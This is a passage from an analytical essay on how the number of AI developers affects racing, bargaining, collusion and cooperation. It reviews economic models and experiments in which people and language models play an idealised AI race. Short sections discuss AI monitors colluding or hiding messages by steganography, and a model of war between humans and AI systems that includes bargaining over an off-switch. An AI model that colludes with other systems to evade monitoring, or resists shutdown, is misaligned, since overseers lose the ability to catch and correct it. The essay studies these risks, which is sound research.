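The table relies on Gan's assumption that adding labs increases the danger only if labs speed up. Gan divides the same total hazard among the labs, so three labs are exactly as dangerous as two at the same pace. This isolates the effect of competition, but it is an odd assumption for judging a real newcomer, which adds another system that could go wrong.

Gan also works out what happens if each lab carries a fixed amount of hazard, set at a third of the original three-lab total. The hurdle becomes:

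V ≥ 3r + 3k(1 − 1/N)P/(P + NB)

With the same values as before, this comes to 7.5% a month for two labs, 8.3% for three, 8.0% for four and 7.5% for five. As the number of labs rises past three, each races a little less hard for two reasons. A head start multiplies a lab's odds of winning, which adds little to its chance of winning when those odds are small. The danger from its own system also no longer shrinks as others join.

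Total risk still rises with each added lab in all the cases Gan calculates, from one lab to five. If four labs raced as hard as three do, their combined hazard would be a third higher and the probability of catastrophe would be 84% instead of 75%. Each lab slows down somewhat when a fourth joins, so the actual probability with four labs must be between 75% and 84%.

So adding developers can increase the danger without making anyone race harder, because more systems could go wrong. I find the fixed-hazard version more convincing for newcomers at the frontier. It probably overstates the danger from a company that trains only weak models, since it gives every lab the same hazard.

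### Mergers, restraint, common rules and publication

If extra developers increase the danger, one remedy is to merge them. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that, except in special cases where more teams are safer, encouraging teams to merge is the most helpful way to reduce risk by changing the number of teams. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that consolidation can improve welfare in some environments. Dziuda suggests combining limits on the number of competitors with support for those that remain.

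In Gan's formula, a single lab's hurdle is r, because it counts all of the hazard and has no rival. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) reach a compatible result in *Racing to Ruin*, which models firms that choose when to stop for good. If firms can see each other's progress perfectly and know that everyone is rational, competition never makes them stop earlier than a monopolist would, and it may make them stop later.

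Even a monopolist may take too much risk, though, because it considers only its own losses. Habits formed during a race can also persist after the rival is gone. Emery and colleagues cite Daniel Ellsberg's observation that the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb, continued to take unnecessary risks after it was clear that Germany would lose the war.

Gan's scenario allows a rough comparison between having fewer labs and several ways of slowing the same three.

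| Arrangement | Catastrophe probability |
|---|---|
| Three labs race | 75% |
| One of the three almost stops capability research | 57% |
| Two labs race | 53% |
| A common rule delays all three by at most 12 months | 47% |
| A common rule sets the pace that is best for the labs jointly | 6% |
| All three publish every capability finding at once | 6% |

When one of three labs cuts capability research to 0.06% of its compute, the other two cut theirs from 50% to 35%. The one lab's restraint achieves 27% of what the same limit would achieve if it applied to all three. UChicago Harris describes a more hopeful result from the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, in which competitors slow down when a developer credibly commits to going slower.

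The number of labs may help explain how rivals respond when one lab slows down. In Gan's model, when one of N equal labs slows down slightly, the others slow down too only if P/B is greater than N(N − 2), where P is the prize. With two labs this always holds. With three, the prize must be worth more than three times B, with four more than eight times, and with five more than 15 times. A head start is most useful to a lab with a middling chance of winning. When there are many labs, each starts with a low chance, so one lab's restraint moves its rivals closer to the middle and gives them more reason to speed up. Voluntary restraint could therefore work between two leading labs but fail among five.

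A common rule avoids this problem because all the labs slow down together, so none loses ground. Gan's best rule would stretch the takeoff period from 18 months to 69. Adding labs doesn't change the pace the rule sets, but it makes the rule more valuable and harder to keep. Under the rule, labs accept delay until V falls to 0.25%, whereas a lab that could cheat would speed up if V was below 5.0% with two labs or 10.6% with four.

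Gan applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026. The accord commits them to safety controls and audits but doesn't limit how fast they develop AI. In the model, if audits raised every lab's safety research from 5% to 25% of its compute, the labs would respond by raising capability research from 50% to 75%. The probability of catastrophe would fall only to 54%, compared with 4% if a common rule also controlled their pace.

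Full publication slows the race in a different way. If every lab publishes its findings at once, they all work from the same frontier and none can get ahead. Each lab's research also makes every lab's system more dangerous, so a lab can no longer leave most of the added risk to others. In the model, these changes give labs the same incentives as the best common rule, without anyone having to set a limit.

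Gan notes that real releases differ from those in the model. A lab that publishes late keeps its head start until then, and a lab that keeps some research private can still use it to get ahead. Today's open-weight models mostly come from developers behind the frontier, so publishing them does little to stop the leaders from pulling away. Published work would also reach foreign rivals and could let many new developers catch up. Gan's model holds the number of labs fixed and leaves out both effects, so it can't show that more openness would make the world safer overall.

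### Whether danger slows developers down

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that the prospect of a larger catastrophe need not make developers more careful. In his two-player model, each player loses the same amount in a catastrophe whoever causes it, so the loss cancels out when a player compares going first with waiting. The result is a "suicide region", where players deploy a system even though they expect it to do more harm than good. Making the catastrophe worse enlarges this region but does not deter players from deploying.

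In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh model two firms that can change their speed at any time, and find that a high enough risk of disaster can keep them from racing. Safety knowledge improves at a steady rate that is slower than the firms' top speed, and both firms risk a disaster whenever the more advanced one gets ahead of that knowledge. If the risk is low, the only equilibrium is to race. At intermediate risk, the firms may either race or keep pace with safety knowledge, and at high risk only keeping pace is stable.

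Suppose two equally advanced firms' profits grow by 4% a year when both race, and safety advances at half their top speed. If both slow to the pace of safety, their profits grow by 2% a year. Racing adds two percentage points of growth, so both firms are better off keeping pace with safety if racing carries the equivalent of a constant disaster risk above 2% a year. But each firm would still like to get ahead while the other waits, so racing can remain an equilibrium even when both would prefer that neither did.

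The models differ on whether a developer makes itself safer by holding back. Tan assumes the other player is already accelerating, so waiting offers no protection. He contrasts this with a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which players decide beforehand whether to cooperate, and cooperation is stable if the harm from a catastrophe exceeds the advantage of going first. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm can pause and expect the other to respond. Adding developers probably brings the real situation closer to the one Tan assumes. In Gan's main model, a lab that holds back removes only its own share of the danger, and that share shrinks as more labs join.

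Restraint also depends on whether developers can see each other's new capabilities. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, when firms can hide new capabilities until they deploy them, a firm that breaks a mutual slowdown can build a bigger lead before its rival reacts. The longer the delay before deployment, the harder it is to sustain the slowdown. This result covers only two firms. Secrecy could plausibly make a slowdown even harder to sustain among ten, because each firm would have more rivals that might cheat, but the model doesn't establish this.

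This seems to contradict the finding of Armstrong and colleagues that teams are safest when they know nothing about each other's capability. But their teams choose a safety level once and can't respond to what others do, so they can use information to learn that the race is close but not to cooperate. Developers that make decisions every month are more like Fudenberg and Koh's firms, so I give more weight to the case for transparency.

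Competition can even cause delay, because firms sometimes hold back to learn for free from a rival's experiments, as Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) find in *AI Safety and Competition*. In their model, a race to the bottom arises when going first is a large advantage, and is more likely when the firms' technologies are similar. Newcomers that copy the leaders' methods could therefore add more to the pressure to race than newcomers that use their own.

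### Assumptions the models share

All these results depend on how much developers gain from being first and, just as much, on how dangerous racing is. In Gan's scenario, three racing labs face a 75% probability of catastrophe if the prize is half of the industry's final value, and 49% if it is a quarter and everything else is unchanged. When Gan assumes that racing at full speed carries a 25% chance of catastrophe, the gap between racing and the best common rule shrinks from 69 percentage points to 21. Below about 12%, the model can't reproduce the assumed pace, because the labs would race faster than that even without a prize. Gan cites surveys in which AI researchers' median estimates of the probability of catastrophe are 5 to 10%, but he expects the risk to be higher during a full-speed takeoff.

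The developers in these models are also more alike than real ones. Gan's labs have the same compute, and Armstrong's teams draw their capabilities from the same range. Falling costs more often add developers with far less money than the leaders, and the models give different results for how much such a newcomer matters. In Armstrong's public information case, a distant follower has no effect. In Gan's contest, a lab that finishes a year behind two tied rivals still has about a 17% chance of winning the prize, so the leaders have some reason to worry about it.

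The modellers also choose the number of developers, then work out how those developers behave. In Sutton's model, competition determines the number instead, and cheaper training doesn't change it. Comparing a two-lab equilibrium with a four-lab one therefore may not show the effect of a fall in costs.

Nobody has tested these models on real AI developers. A good test would need records of each developer's safety spending before and after a rival caught up, and there are only a handful of frontier developers to compare. Experiments on idealised races, such as *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), can check some of the behaviour the models assume, but they can't measure how large the real prize is or how dangerous the real systems are.

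## How more parties change bargaining and cooperation

Fighting harms both sides, so two sides that roughly know how a fight would end can both gain by agreeing to a similar outcome without fighting. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon 1995) asks why wars still happen. Much of the later research on war builds on Fearon's answer, and several writers have applied it to AI. But his basic model has only two sides, and its most reassuring result, that both can gain from a peaceful agreement, can fail when there are three.

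### Why two sides fight when a deal would suit both

Suppose A and B both want a prize worth 100. A would win a fight with probability 60%, and fighting would cost each side 10. On average, A gets 60 − 10 = 50 from fighting and B gets 40 − 10 = 30. Any deal that gives A between 50 and 70 therefore leaves both better off. More generally, if the prize is worth 1, A wins with probability p, and fighting costs the two sides c_A and c_B, both prefer a deal when A's share is between:

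p − c_A and p + c_B

This range is as wide as the total loss that fighting would cause the two sides, so there is some deal both could accept whenever fighting causes any loss. Fearon assumes that the sides can divide the prize however they like and that neither prefers a gamble for the whole prize to a certain share worth the same on average.

The sides may still fight if each has information that the other lacks. Suppose they are dividing a prize worth 100, and each would lose 10 by fighting. If A thinks it has a 60% chance of winning and B thinks its own chance is 70%, A will accept no less than 50 and B no less than 60, which together is more than the prize is worth. Comparing evidence would help, but each side has a reason to exaggerate its strength to get a better deal.

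Each side can also hide how much it minds fighting. Suppose A knows only that B puts the harm from a fight at either 10 or 30. B would accept as little as 30 in the first case and 10 in the second. If A offers 30, it keeps 70 for certain. If A offers 10, it keeps 90 when the harm to B is 30, but gets a fight worth 50 when the harm is 10. With a 60% chance that the harm is 30, the low offer is worth 0.6 × 90 + 0.4 × 50 = 74 to A on average. That is more than 70, so A makes the low offer and accepts a 40% chance of a fight. B can't prevent this by saying the harm is only 10, because it would say so either way.

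A deal can also fail because one side will later have a reason to break it, which Fearon calls a commitment problem. Suppose the prize is worth 100 a year for ten years, each side loses 10 by fighting, and B's chance of winning a fight will drop from 40% to 10% after the first year. Fighting now is worth 0.4 × 1,000 − 10 = 390 to B and 590 to A, so both would be better off if A let B have 400 over the ten years. But even if A hands over the whole 100 in the first year, it will have little reason to hand over the other 300, because B could by then expect only 0.1 × 900 − 10 = 80 from a fight. B foresees this and attacks while its chance of winning is still 40%.

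His third explanation, which he finds the least convincing, is that the sides are competing for something that can't be divided, such as a throne. They could pay compensation, take turns or draw lots, as Mafia bosses apparently did to share out construction contracts. Powell (2006) argues that such cases are really commitment problems. A lottery with 60:40 odds would spare A and B a fight only if the loser accepted the result.

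*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that private information and especially commitment problems create a significant risk of pre-emptive war between states competing over advanced AI.

### When three parties need a single answer

A third party doesn't necessarily make a deal impossible. *More dangerous than dyads* (Gallop, 2016) shows that three well-informed states that keep their promises can always divide a good in a way that all of them prefer to war. But they may find no such deal if they must agree on one policy for everyone.

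Suppose three equally strong states are negotiating a common limit on AI training, on a scale from 0 (a ban) to 100 (no limit). A wants 0, B wants 50 and C wants 100. Each state's loss is the distance between the limit that is set and the one it wants. Whoever wins a war sets the limit, but fighting adds 12.5 to A's loss, 50 to B's and 10 to C's.

If A fights B and C stays out, the limit ends up at 0 or 50 with equal probability, which is 25 points from A's favourite on average. The war costs A another 12.5, so A rejects any limit above 37.5. If C fights A and B stays out, the limit ends up at 0 or 100, which is 50 points from C's favourite on average. The war costs C another 10, so C rejects any limit below 40. No limit is acceptable to both A and C, even though all three have full information and would keep any promise.

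The third state can also prevent the war. With these numbers, C would join a war between A and B, because it would rather lose 10 points by fighting than let them set the limit without it. A three-way war would produce an average limit of 50, and A would lose another 12.5 points by fighting, so A will now accept any limit up to 62.5. A limit of 50 suits all three better than war. But the prospect of C joining doesn't always deter A. If B were three times as strong and wanted a limit of 10, and A would lose only 10 points by fighting, A would reject any limit above 36 even if it expected C to join. C would still reject any limit below 40, so no limit would be acceptable to both.

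Gallop ran his model with 6,888,000 combinations of strengths, costs and preferences, and 75,051 of them, about 1.1%, ended in war. With only two states, none would have. The 1.1% depends on which combinations he chose, so it is a poor guide to how often real disputes end in war. War was more common in the model when the states wanted very different policies and when they were closely matched in strength. Real disputes between states have led to war about seven times as often when they involved more than two parties, though this may partly be because serious disputes draw in more parties.

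This suggests that extra parties hinder common rules on AI more than they hinder deals over chips or customers. The parties can divide chips or customers among themselves, but a cap on training runs or a ban on publishing weights has to be much the same for everyone.

Even a divisible prize may have no stable division when parties can form coalitions. Suppose any two of three firms can shut out the third and share a market worth 100. If A and B agree to take 50 each, C can offer A 60 to switch sides, and B can then offer C more than the 40 it would keep. No division is stable, because any pair with less than 100 between them would gain by breaking away, and giving every pair at least 100 would take 150 in total. A stable division exists only if forming a coalition uses up at least a third of the prize.

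An outsider can also disrupt a deal. *Rationalist Explanations for Two-Front War* models a state with an enemy on either side, and finds that private information on one front can lead to war on both. The second enemy may join in because the result of the first war will change the balance of power, or the state in the middle may attack one enemy to become stronger against the other. Two states can therefore fight even though neither has misjudged the other.

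### Getting everyone to sign

Private information becomes a bigger problem in large groups where everyone has to agree. Mailath and Postlewaite (1990) prove in *Asymmetric Information Bargaining Problems with Many Agents* that when each party's gain or loss from a decision is known only to that party and is independent of the others', the chance of the group making a worthwhile change falls towards zero as the group grows.

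Suppose 100 AI developers consider a joint inspection system that would cost $10 million per developer. Each developer privately values the system at either $20 million or $5 million, with equal probability. Together they value it at about $1.25 billion, more than its $1 billion cost. But a developer that values it at $20 million can claim to value it at $5 million and ask to pay no more than that. One claim among 100 is very unlikely to decide whether the system goes ahead, so every such developer has a reason to make the low claim. If they all do, the organisers can raise only $500 million.

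Understating the system's value is riskier with only two developers. If one values it at $20 million but claims $5 million, and the other really does value it at $5 million, the project collapses and the first developer loses something worth $20 million to it. A larger group could reduce free-riding by excluding developers that don't pay, for instance by refusing to certify their models. Exclusion won't help if the main benefit is a lower risk of catastrophe, because non-payers get that anyway.

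Parties may also hold out for more than their share. *Commitment and Conflict in Unanimity Bargaining* (Miettinen and Vanberg, 2024) models n parties that divide a prize over repeated rounds. Before each round, a party can announce the smallest share it will accept. The announcement binds the party with probability ρ. Otherwise, the party can use a loophole to back down, as when new evidence gives a government an excuse. A randomly chosen party then proposes a division.

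When everyone has to agree, there is always an equilibrium in which each party demands all the gains from a deal and hopes that the others will back down. They reach a deal in a given round only if at least n − 1 of them have loopholes, which happens with probability:

(1 − ρ)^(n−1) × (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

If ρ is 0.5, this is 50% for three parties, 19% for five and 1% for ten.

The parties could instead each demand an equal share and agree immediately. This is stable only if ρ is at least 63% for three parties, 82% for five and 92% for ten. A party gains by demanding more than an equal share only if another party has a loophole, which is more likely in a larger group.

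In the model, delay disappears if a deal needs the consent of all parties but one. The others can then leave out a party that demands too much, so nobody holds out. This rule might work for an agreement to share computing power. It would be much less useful for a pause in frontier training, because the party that didn't sign could keep training. Miettinen and Vanberg accept that their model omits the harm a decision might do to those who didn't agree to it.

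After parties sign an agreement, each of them has to keep it. If each party independently has a 95% chance of doing so, the chance that all of them do is 90% for two parties, 77% for five and 60% for ten. One party's breach may also lead others to leave.

### Mediators, guarantors and balancers

Some extra parties make deals easier to reach. Gallop notes that much of the earlier research finds that third parties help states overcome a lack of information. A mediator can hear each side's real limits and suggest a deal without revealing those limits to the other side. Both sides may still lie to the mediator, so this works best when the mediator can check some of what they claim.

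An outside guarantor can solve a commitment problem. In the ten-year example, A could save 220 by paying B only 80 after the first year instead of the promised 300. If a guarantor could reliably fine A more than 220 for doing that, B could believe the promise and wouldn't need to attack. The guarantor must be strong enough to impose the fine and still be willing to do so years later, which is another commitment problem.

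A balancer prevents war by being ready to join it, as C does in the first version of the dispute over training limits. Gallop gives the example of Taiwan, arguing that China accepts a compromise because it expects the United States to intervene if China invades. He also points out that uncertainty can help prevent war when no deal would satisfy three well-informed states, because a state that overestimates the moderates' strength may accept terms it would otherwise fight to change.

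These roles require particular abilities and interests, and a newcomer with a cheap AI model may have neither. A tenth developer, similar in strength to the other nine, makes a treaty harder to negotiate, but it can serve as a guarantor only if the others have reason to fear or trust it.

### Cooperation without a contract

Parties that deal with one another repeatedly can sometimes cooperate without anyone to enforce their agreement, because a party that cheats loses the benefits of future cooperation. Suppose N identical sellers charge the same high price and earn a total profit of 1 each period, so each gets 1/N. A seller that charges slightly less takes the whole profit for one period. The others then cut their prices, and nobody makes a profit after that.

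Let δ be the discount factor, the value today of receiving 1 in the next period. Charging the high price forever is worth:

1/N + δ/N + δ²/N + … = 1/(N(1 − δ))

Undercutting the others is worth 1. The sellers can therefore keep the price high only if:

δ ≥ 1 − 1/N

Collusion is harder to sustain with more sellers, because each seller's share of the profit shrinks while the reward for cheating stays the same. To keep colluding, two sellers need a discount factor (the value they place on the next period's profit relative to this period's) of at least 0.5, ten need 0.9 and 100 need 0.99. The German petrol stations fit this pattern, since margins rose most where there were only two competitors.

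A period in this model is the time the other sellers take to notice a price cut and respond. At an interest rate of 5% a year, δ is about 0.95 for a one-year period, and at most 21 sellers can collude. For a one-day period, the limit is about 7,500. AI agents that constantly watch one another's prices could therefore collude in much larger groups than the usual examples suggest. In practice, high prices would attract newcomers, and sellers with different costs would find it harder to agree on a price, so the real limit is probably far lower.

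AI developers find it harder to sustain an agreement to train more slowly. Suppose their payoffs are like the sellers' and they value a gain next year at 80% of the same gain today. If they take a year to discover cheating, at most five of them can sustain the agreement. If they take two years, the effective discount factor is 0.64 and at most two can. If cheating lets a developer win the race outright, the others can't punish it later, so the threat of punishment can't sustain an agreement even between two developers.

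Agreements are also harder to enforce when no one can tell who broke them. Sellers who agree to fix prices can punish a cheat without knowing who it was, because a price war hurts all of them. But if ten states promise not to attack one another's data centres and someone attacks one anonymously, the victim has nine suspects. Retaliating against all of them would punish at least eight innocent states, and picking the wrong one could start a new conflict. Cheap AI agents make attackers harder to identify, because people can easily hide their links to them.

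Adding parties makes both helpful and harmful cooperation harder, but perhaps not equally. Prices are easy to observe and agents can respond to a change within seconds, whereas a secret training run may go unnoticed for months. An agreement between developers could therefore break down with far fewer parties than it would take to stop agents from keeping prices high.

Having more AI systems can also protect against collusion between those that are supposed to check one another. Hammond and colleagues observe that a growing number of AI safety proposals rely on several systems, and they list collusion as a threat to these proposals. They also mention steganography, in which systems hide messages in ordinary-looking text. Suppose each monitor has a 90% chance of not reporting another system's misbehaviour. If ten monitors decide independently, there is a 35% chance that none of them reports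 it. If they are copies that always make the same decision, the chance is still 90%.

### Bargaining between AI systems

stefan.torges (2021), in *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict*, a summary of an article for the Center on Long-Term Risk, argues that several very capable AI systems could fail to bargain with one another, with catastrophic results. Aligning each system with its developer wouldn't be enough to prevent this, and developers couldn't safely leave the systems to solve it.

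Very capable AI systems could still fail to reach agreement because bargaining well is a separate skill from general competence. For instance, if two systems have learned incompatible ideas of a fair share, more intelligence could help each predict the breakdown without giving either a reason to concede.

According to the summary, developers could build separate but compatible systems, or one joint system. The joint system would be better for the world, it suggests, but developers may have weak reasons to prefer separate ones. A joint system has no rival to bargain with, but its developers must first agree on what it should do, so the bargaining happens earlier, when people can still take their time. More developers would make either option harder. Each new system has to be compatible with all the existing ones, and a joint system that needs everyone's consent lets any developer hold out.

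Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, applies Fearon's model to a war between humans and AI systems. He assumes that the AI systems have goals that conflict with ours, can reason strategically and are about as powerful as humanity. He argues that such a war is more likely than one between human states, for three reasons.

The first is disagreement about who would win. Test scores can't be converted into a chance of victory, and there are no past wars between humans and AI to learn from. Goldstein also expects people to be overconfident, because many will assume that AI systems will always be obedient.

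AI systems may also quickly become more powerful, which would give humans a reason to attack early. Some compromises would themselves change the balance of power. For example, if humans and AI systems negotiated over an off-switch, a deal that gave humans the switch would weaken the AI systems in the next negotiation.

The third is that the two sides may fail to limit a war once it starts. Human armies can rely on obvious limits, such as stopping at a coastline or not using nuclear weapons. AI systems may have no territory or civilians, so limits that apply to both sides are harder to find. Goldstein illustrates this with a game in which each side gets a payoff of 0.4 if both limit the war and 0.1 if neither does. If only one holds back, it gets 0 and the other gets 0.3. Holding back is the better choice only if a side thinks the other is more than 50% likely to do the same.

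Extending Goldstein's game to more parties makes restraint harder. Suppose ten parties are at war and a limit works only if all of them respect it. If they decide independently, each party must be about 93% sure of each of the others holding back to be more than 50% sure that all nine will.

Goldstein's argument covers only two sides, humans and AIs. He says it applies whether the AI side is a single system, a swarm of copies or a government of different systems, so it doesn't show that having more AI systems makes war more likely. It also leaves out the likelihood that many AI systems would work for rival states and companies, which could put people and AI systems on every side. A state might even help another state's AI systems against their owners.

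His point about shifts in power is still relevant to falling costs. Goldstein cites later work by Fearon which finds that rational sides can often reach a bargain when power shifts gradually, and he concludes that sudden jumps are among the most dangerous. A steady fall in training costs gives rivals time to adjust, but a published model could suddenly give a weak state AI that is nearly as good as the best available. Its rivals can download the same model, though, so publication might narrow a gap in power instead of creating one. A secret breakthrough by one developer or state looks more dangerous in this respect.

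Goldstein suggests measuring AI capabilities better, limiting how fast they grow, making AI systems more like humans and giving them a role in democratic institutions. The first two would also help rival states or developers avoid conflict, because better measurement reduces disagreement about who is stronger and limiting growth slows shifts in power.

### Commitments that software can make

AI could make some promises easier to believe. Hammond and colleagues suggest research on systems that can inspect or simulate one another, and on ways to monitor agreements without exposing private data. Suppose two firms would both gain from sharing security data, but each would prefer to receive data without giving any. If their AI agents can read each other's programs, each can follow the rule "share only if the other agent follows this rule". Neither firm gains by changing its agent, because a changed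 agent receives nothing.

This works less well in a large group. If each program has a 1% chance of containing a harmless error that breaks the match, two programs match 98% of the time, but a hundred all match only 37% of the time. A large group would therefore need a rule that tolerates some differences without accepting programs that cheat.

A short program is also much easier to verify than a large AI model, so developers could put the promise in separate, simpler software. For example, a program could hold a deposit and pay it to the other parties if an inspection found a breach, though everyone would still have to trust the inspection.

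The ability to make binding promises also makes threats more effective. Suppose an attacker demands 30 from a company and threatens to destroy a system that the company values at 100. Carrying out the threat would cost the attacker 20 and gain it nothing, so the company can reasonably refuse. If the attacker can prove that its agent will attack automatically unless the company pays, the company is better off paying. The company might protect itself by proving that its own agent will never pay. But if each side commits before learning of the other's commitment, the attack goes ahead and they lose 120 between them. Hammond and colleagues include both extortion and mistaken commitments among the risks of agents that can bind themselves.

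In Miettinen and Vanberg's model, more reliable commitments make an equal split more stable, but they also make deadlock last longer. Suppose AI makes each commitment 99% likely to hold. Three parties that each demand an equal share would then have no reason to demand more. But if all three start by demanding everything, their chance of reaching a deal in a given round is about 1 in 3,400.

Faster negotiation has a similar double effect. If loopholes appear at a fixed rate, a short round has fewer of them than a long one. A party then has little to gain from demanding more than its share, so an immediate deal is always possible when rounds are short enough. But a stand-off between parties that all demand everything gets worse, because several loopholes have to appear in the same round to end it. Miettinen and Vanberg warn that their result assumes parties can renew their commitments before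 every round, however short.

The outcome therefore depends heavily on the parties' opening demands. Developers could agree on modest opening demands before they deploy their agents, which is easier for three developers than for 30. Hammond and colleagues also suggest keeping humans in the loop and limiting agents' power to commit themselves. A person who can overrule an agent gives it a way out of a stand-off, but also gives others less reason to believe its promises.

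## Experiments on racing and cooperation as groups grow

Researchers have people or language models play simplified versions of the AI race, because they can't rerun the real one with more developers. A few of these experiments vary the number of players, but most of those change the payoffs at the same time.

### A race between two people

In July 2026, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han published *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. They recruited people online to play as companies racing for technological supremacy, and analysed the choices of 338 people from 172 pairs. In each round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe at the same time. Safe moved a company forward one step and Unsafe 1.5 steps. The race had a 20% chance of ending after the fifth round and each later round, which gives an average of nine rounds.

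Choosing Unsafe also earned a player more points in every round. If both players chose Safe, each earned 1 point, and if both chose Unsafe, each earned 2. If their choices differed, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. The player who had moved furthest at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize. But a winner, unlike a loser, could suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the treatment.

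These rules reward a player who gets barely ahead. Suppose the race lasts nine rounds, the cap is 90% and the rival always chooses Safe. A player who also always chooses Safe ties and earns 59 points. A player who chooses Unsafe once wins 110.4 points but has a 10% chance of losing them, for an average of 99. A player who chooses Unsafe every time averages only 12. The rival has the same incentive to choose Unsafe once, and if both do, they tie again.

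From the second round on, participants chose Unsafe 64% of the time when the cap was 10%, and 56% when it was 60% or 90%. The researchers had planned to compare the 60% and 90% caps, and found no significant difference between them. They added the 10% treatment later. Participants' appetite for risk, measured in a separate gambling task, did not predict how often they chose Unsafe.

The findings about rivals' behaviour came from exploring the data afterwards. In the fullest analysis, participants who had just chosen Safe had about 1.8 times the odds of choosing Unsafe next if their rival had just chosen Unsafe. That would raise a 50% chance of choosing Unsafe to 65%. If both players had just chosen Safe, each step a participant was behind multiplied the odds by about 1.3, which would raise a 50% chance to 57%. Falling a whole step behind takes two rounds in which only the rival chooses Unsafe.

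The effect of falling behind is not robust, despite the paper's title. It is barely statistically significant (p = 0.048), and is not significant if the analysis leaves out participants' first moves. The estimated effect reverses after participants' own Unsafe moves, and a simpler analysis that doesn't separate these situations finds no clear effect of position. The response to the rival's last move is more robust, but it falls from 1.8 times the odds to 1.3 times (p = 0.057) in a regression that allows some pairs to be more aggressive than others throughout, so part of it may reflect differences between pairs.

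Every race had two players, so the experiment doesn't test whether more rivals make people more reckless. It also had no treatment without a rival. A setback hurt only the winner, so a participant who chose Unsafe risked a few pounds of their own winnings, whereas a developer that neglects safety may endanger everyone.

### The same race with language models

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) gave the same game to seven models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. In each game, copies of the same model played both companies. Over the first five rounds, the share of Unsafe choices was 17% for GPT-5-nano, 22% for Claude Sonnet 5, 33% for Claude Opus 5, 54% for GPT-5.4-nano and between 73% and 83% for the three Gemini models. The share for people was 56%.

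A model can have an average close to the human one and still play differently from people. When the researchers grouped similar sequences of moves, they found eleven common patterns. People used all eleven, but 95% of GPT-5-nano's sequences fell into three mostly safe ones. Claude Opus 5 chose Unsafe almost every time when the cap on the risk was low and almost never when it was high. The rival's last move was the best predictor of what people and Claude Sonnet 5 would do next, but it barely helped predict GPT-5-nano's choices, which depended more on the model's position in the race.

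To include more companies, Pham and colleagues used a general rule for the payoffs. If k of N companies choose Safe in a round:

D = k + 1.5(N − k)

Each Safe company earns 4/D − 1

Each Unsafe company earns 6/D

With two companies, the payoffs are the same as in the human experiment. The companies always share 4 points, and each one that chooses Safe loses 1 point. The prize for winning stays at 100 however many companies compete. The table shows the resulting payoffs and how often two models chose Unsafe.

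| Companies | Each earns per round if all choose Safe | Each earns per round if all choose Unsafe | Each one's share of the prize if all tie | GPT-5-nano, Unsafe | GPT-5.4-nano, Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.33 | 1.33 | 33 | 16% | 84% |
| 4 | 0 | 1.00 | 25 | 27% | 87% |
| 5 | −0.20 | 0.80 | 20 | 22% | 84% |

Neither model took steadily more risks as the number of companies grew. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe most often in groups of four, and GPT-5.4-nano's choices barely changed, even though five companies that all play safe lose money every round. There were only ten races for each combination of model, group size and risk cap. Pham and colleagues don't claim to have isolated the effect of group size, because the payoffs and the length of the prompt changed with it.

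The experiments included no matching races with two companies. GPT-5.4-nano chose Unsafe far more often with two rivals (84%) than with one (54%), but the lower figure comes from a separate set of races and covers only the first five rounds, so the difference may have little to do with the extra rival.

An experiment that kept the payoffs for all-Safe, all-Unsafe and tied races the same for every group size would better show whether having more rivals alone makes players reckless. But a real newcomer also takes customers and lowers everyone else's chance of winning, so an experiment on the full effect of entry should let the payoffs change as they would in a real market. The rule that Pham and colleagues used is closer to this second approach, though nobody has checked its numbers against the AI industry.

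The wording of the prompt affected choices much more than the number of companies did. Describing a company's executive as very willing to take risks, instead of very cautious, raised the share of Unsafe choices by 51 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. The largest difference between group sizes was 11 points. In larger races, the description also reversed the effect of position. Without it, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 20% of the time when leading and 33% when last, consistent with a fear of falling behind. With a risk-seeking executive, the figures were 63% and 50%. Pham and colleagues suspect the reversal occurs because companies that often choose Unsafe tend to end up in the lead.

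It is also unclear how well some models follow the game. In an audit, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model outside the main seven, correctly recalled the rules 97% of the time, but updated the state of the race correctly only 22% of the time and calculated expected payoffs correctly only 17% of the time. Qwen never chose Unsafe at any level of risk when the game was presented as a technology race, but did so up to a third of the time when the same game was given other stories. Larger models may do better, but a model's moves are weak evidence of strategy unless it can keep track of who is winning.

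### Contributing and sharing in larger groups

Larger groups are expensive to test if a model has to choose every move. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, had Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini write strategies and turn them into short programs, which then played against each other for 20 rounds. Half of the strategies were "Collective", written to put the group first, and half were "Selfish". The programs played three games:

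- public goods: each player keeps a point or contributes it, and everyone gets an equal share of double the total contributions;
- collective risk: everyone receives 2 points if at least half of the players give up a point each;
- shared resource: each player harvests moderately or heavily from a stock that regrows, and the stock disappears for good if everyone harvests heavily when it is full.

Willis and colleagues then simulated 512 users, each of whom chose a model and an attitude and tended to copy users who earned more. The table shows the outcome after about 2,000 rounds of copying. Welfare is the total payoff on a scale from the worst possible result (0%) to the best (100%).

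| Game | Welfare, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 64 | Collective users, groups of 4 | Collective users, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 65% | 4% | 40% | 11% |
| Collective risk | 57% | 23% | 18% | 9% |
| Shared resource | 91% | 15% | 56% | 19% |

Small groups can protect cooperation because some of them contain no Selfish players. If half of all users are Collective, about one in 16 random groups of four is entirely Collective. Such groups can earn a lot, which gives other users a reason to copy them. A random group of 64 almost always includes Selfish players, and they nearly always have someone to exploit.

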